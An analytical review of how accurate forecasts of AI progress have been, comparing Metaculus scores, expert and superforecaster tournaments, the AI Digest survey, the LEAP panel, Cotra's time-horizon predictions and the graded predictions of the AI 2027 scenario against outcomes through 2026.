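| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community prediction, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

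On AI questions, the community prediction a year ahead had a Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. But this score comes from only 13 questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave each of 13 independent questions either 30% or 70% would average 0.21, but would score 0.254 or worse about one time in six.

The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions. Perhaps users with good records knew much more about AI than the typical user, but 13 questions are too few to be confident about that either.

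### Simulating a perfectly calibrated crowd

Metaculus replied in May 2023 that the poor score came from too small a sample. Its staff included every AI-related category on the site and found 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, on which the community prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. They then used a simulation to ask how good a score a perfectly calibrated crowd would get on the same 64 questions:

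1. Take the average community prediction for each question, say 30%, and assume that it is the true probability.
2. Choose an outcome for each question at random using that probability. The 30% question gets a "yes" in about three of every ten runs.
3. Compare the forecasts with these invented outcomes and calculate the Brier score.
4. Repeat this many times to see how much the score varies through luck alone.

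The simulated crowd is perfectly calibrated by design, yet it scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a poor score on uncertain questions. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability p expects a score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 for a 30% chance.

Metaculus concluded that the data could not rule out perfect calibration, which seems right. But this doesn't support its further claim that nobody could call the forecasts "near chance", because a perfectly calibrated crowd may still know almost nothing. A better answer to the critics is that the forecasts scored 0.207, which is lower than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Metaculus did not report the share of its 64 questions that resolved "yes", so it is unclear how much lower 0.207 is than the score for always giving the base rate.

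The simulation also treats the 64 outcomes as independent. They probably weren't, so luck could move the real score further than it moves the simulated scores, which makes 0.207 even weaker evidence against calibration.

Metaculus also scored 88 questions that asked for a quantity or a date, using the continuous ranked probability score. This method treats a forecast distribution as many yes-or-no forecasts, such as "will the result be below 60%?" and "below 61%?", and averages their Brier scores. The community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap, but this baseline is easy to beat because forecasters can usually rule out much of the range. One of the reply's authors later acknowledged that the community had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst.

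### Biases that cancelled out

The clearest evidence on the direction of Metaculus's errors comes from a tournament commissioned by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. According to Metaculus's *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), the tournament had a $50,000 prize pool and ran from December 2020 to May 2023. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell in the Metaculus Prediction's distribution. If forecasts are well calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with a tenth below the 10th percentile and half below the 50th. Outcomes cluster in the high percentiles when forecasters expect too little progress.

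For all the questions together, Prieto found an even spread and no sign of bias. The separate categories looked different:

| Category | Direction of the error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Forecasters expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Forecasters expected too much |
| Number of research publications | Forecasters expected too much |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too much, but consistent with no bias |

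The overall result therefore hid errors in opposite directions. One interpretation is that AI improved surprisingly fast on tests while its effects elsewhere lagged. Prieto was cautious about this interpretation because some of the other measures had little to do with AI progress. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had also pushed up chip prices. Prieto was about 80% confident that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, and expected them to have learned from the mistake.

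Some distributions were also very narrow. On one question about COCO, a test of how well AI finds objects in images, the median forecast was 57.36 and the middle half of the distribution ran from 57.32 to 57.61. The result was 58.7, little more than a point above the median but at the 97th percentile. When forecasters expected too much, outcomes fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, outcomes would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th, so this pattern is hard to reconcile with the even spread that Prieto found overall.

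The forecasts were only slightly better than treating every value as equally likely. On average they scored 0.701 bits above that baseline, compared with 2.17 bits for all of Metaculus's questions about quantities. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, objected to the comparison because many tournament questions stopped taking forecasts more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. But Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the wait for resolution grew longer.

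An earlier and smaller Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, did better. Its forecasters included some of the site's best users and AI safety experts. They scored 1.766 bits on 11 questions about quantities, and their forecasts were not consistently too high or too low.

### The record since 2023

No analysis since 2023 seems to have scored Metaculus's AI forecasts as a group. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2026, they still relied on Steinhardt's results from 2022 and 2023 and called for systematic tracking of how accurate different kinds of forecasters are. Metaculus published a review called *AI Forecasting in 2026* that May, but it is about how well AI systems forecast world events.

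*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares language models with human forecasters, gives a more recent score for Metaculus as a whole. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 yes-or-no questions, while the three language models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The paper does not give a separate score for questions about AI, on which the community had done unusually badly in 2023.

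## What experts and superforecasters predicted for 2024 to 2026

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. For its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. It rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results that occurred:

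| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and a year later several got a perfect score.

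All four results depended on better language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. But however closely they were linked, all four together can't be more likely than the least likely one. The superforecasters' predictions therefore imply a chance of at most 2.3% for the combination, and the experts' predictions imply at most 8.6%.

### A tie across 38 questions

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

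The experts' lead on the four AI questions has little effect on the average across all 38. As a rough illustration, if the four were treated as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score on them would be 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. Spread over all 38 questions, that difference shrinks to 0.025, which slightly worse expert forecasts on the other 34 could cancel.

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts also expected more from AI than superforecasters did, and there they were more accurate. Their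 advantage on AI may therefore come partly from general optimism about their own fields.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. These algorithms were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation because individual errors partly cancelled out, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend algorithm. This result is weak evidence about forecasts of AI benchmarks, where assuming no change would have failed badly.

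### The AI Digest survey

In December 2024, the publication AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyze the answers. Half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the median forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was 2047. The AI Digest survey therefore tests the forecasts of people who already expected AI to advance quickly.

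| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

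The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it appears, because OpenAI announced o3 around the time of the survey. The model raised the record from 2% to 24%, which made forecasting much easier for respondents who answered later. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from one model's performance on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher.

Forecasters underestimated AI scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 points. Some had not extrapolated the trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on such a test.

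Respondents did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion because it used out-of-date numbers for OpenAI. But revenue grew to about 4.8 times the correct starting figure in a year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point.

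But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later, so a good record on next year's benchmarks doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

### The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel were more cautious than AI Digest's readers. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

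That score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the previous leading models had solved only one each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The benchmark may therefore exaggerate the jump in ability, but the experts were forecasting the score, and their forecasts were far too low.

Todd compared several of the panel's forecasts with results up to October 2026. Todd puts the LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters were more accurate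 about the wider economy, where most expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

Panelists also forecast AI models' time horizons, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours has an estimated 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers forecasts made between April 20 and May 11, 2026. At the start of that period, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos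 Preview.

Superforecasters no longer predicted slower progress than experts on this subject. They expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

### Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who placed third in the AI Digest survey, made a similar prediction in January 2026. The longest 50% time horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If the long-run trend continued, it would reach slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

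In February, METR published an estimate for the next version, Opus 4.6, which it corrected in early March to about 12 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote in early March that the January forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra based this partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

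It may be hard to establish whether 24 hours was too low. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was using. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data would reduce recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and increase their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A different curve could therefore make the LEAP panel's forecasts look better or much worse.

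The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

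METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Cotra had also made ten less technical predictions, giving five tasks an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of 2026 and five harder ones a 20% chance. If those probabilities were well calibrated, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should succeed. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed them in August:

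- **Easier tasks.** AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest olympiad problem. It could probably make a simple visual novel. A coherent four-minute video seemed on track, and planning a child's birthday party was unclear.
- **Harder tasks.** AI had not matched top players at a complex new game, planned a wedding, or made a festival-quality film or an excellent long game. Writing a publishable mathematics paper was ambiguous, because AI had found important proofs but might not explain them well enough.

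Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. The final count could still be close to four and one, so the probabilities may prove well calibrated even though many of the successes came early.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI improving fast enough to automate AI research and then reach superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its measurable predictions with events and gave each a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. In February 2026, they estimated an overall pace of about 65%, at which a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July after a preliminary analysis of newer data.

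The predictions behind the combined figure varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario at that point.

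The overall pace also depends on how the predictions are combined. It is an average across categories, but for the February data, the mean of the individual predictions is 75% and their median is 84%. Progress on time horizons was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model, but 66% as fast as on the originally published curve, which contained an error.

*AI 2027* does not give a probability for each event, so it can't show whether its authors were well calibrated. Todd notes that the scenario was the path they thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. So they could have expected reality to be slower than the scenario.

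Newer evidence has not settled how close the scenario was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that the roughly twofold speedup METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and found that its 80% time horizons were more than 110 times too long. Both could be right, because research can speed up while AI still fails at long, messy tasks, and because METR's tasks are much cleaner than most real work.

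Some predictions by company leaders failed more clearly. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, Mowshowitz put the actual share at about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of code that reached production. In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.

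Todd judged that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, because what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. The delays were short, but some developments took three times as long as predicted.

A yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, found that nine of the 12 predictions it covered for 2025 were too optimistic about AI or its effects. One was too pessimistic, one was partly right and one was correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, who predicted that no system would complete more than four tasks on a list of difficult ones.

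According to the review, its sample is subject to a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Most of the 12 also lacked probabilities, so, like *AI 2027*, they can't be checked for calibration.

### Todd's explanations for the low forecasts

Todd offered two reasons for having underestimated progress, especially in early 2025. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread progress at low scores. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

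The time-horizon forecasts can help test the first explanation. Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, but every 135 days in 2025. The table applies both rates to the starting points that Cotra and the LEAP panel had. METR has found very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, so the same rates should roughly fit both.

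| Forecast | Slow trend | Fast trend | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 50% horizon after one year | 16 hours | 31 hours | 24 hours |
| LEAP experts, 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.4 hours |
| LEAP superforecasters, same question | 3.5 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.5 hours |

Cotra's forecast was halfway between the trends, which fits Todd's explanation. The LEAP medians, however, matched the slow trend almost exactly, so the typical panelist gave little weight to the recent speedup. Todd's own forecast for the same question was six hours, slightly above the fast trend.

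LiveCodeBench Pro fits the second explanation. The leading models had each solved one of the 15 problems, or about 7%, and the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 meant solving only one more. But AI Digest's respondents did not make this mistake on FrontierMath, and their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the starting score was already 35%. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned much as Todd recommends, arguing that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve. The median forecast there was seven points too high.

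Neither explanation covers the 2022 tournament, which took place before the 2024 speedup. The explanations don't fit the revenue forecasts well either, because respondents projected rapid exponential growth but revenue grew even faster.

Another explanation Todd mentions, that forecasters gave too little weight to further acceleration, fits more of the misses. Even forecasts based on recent data could be too low. One group of researchers used results up to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could complete without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably already reaches 15 to 40 minutes, with a rough range of eight minutes to an hour.
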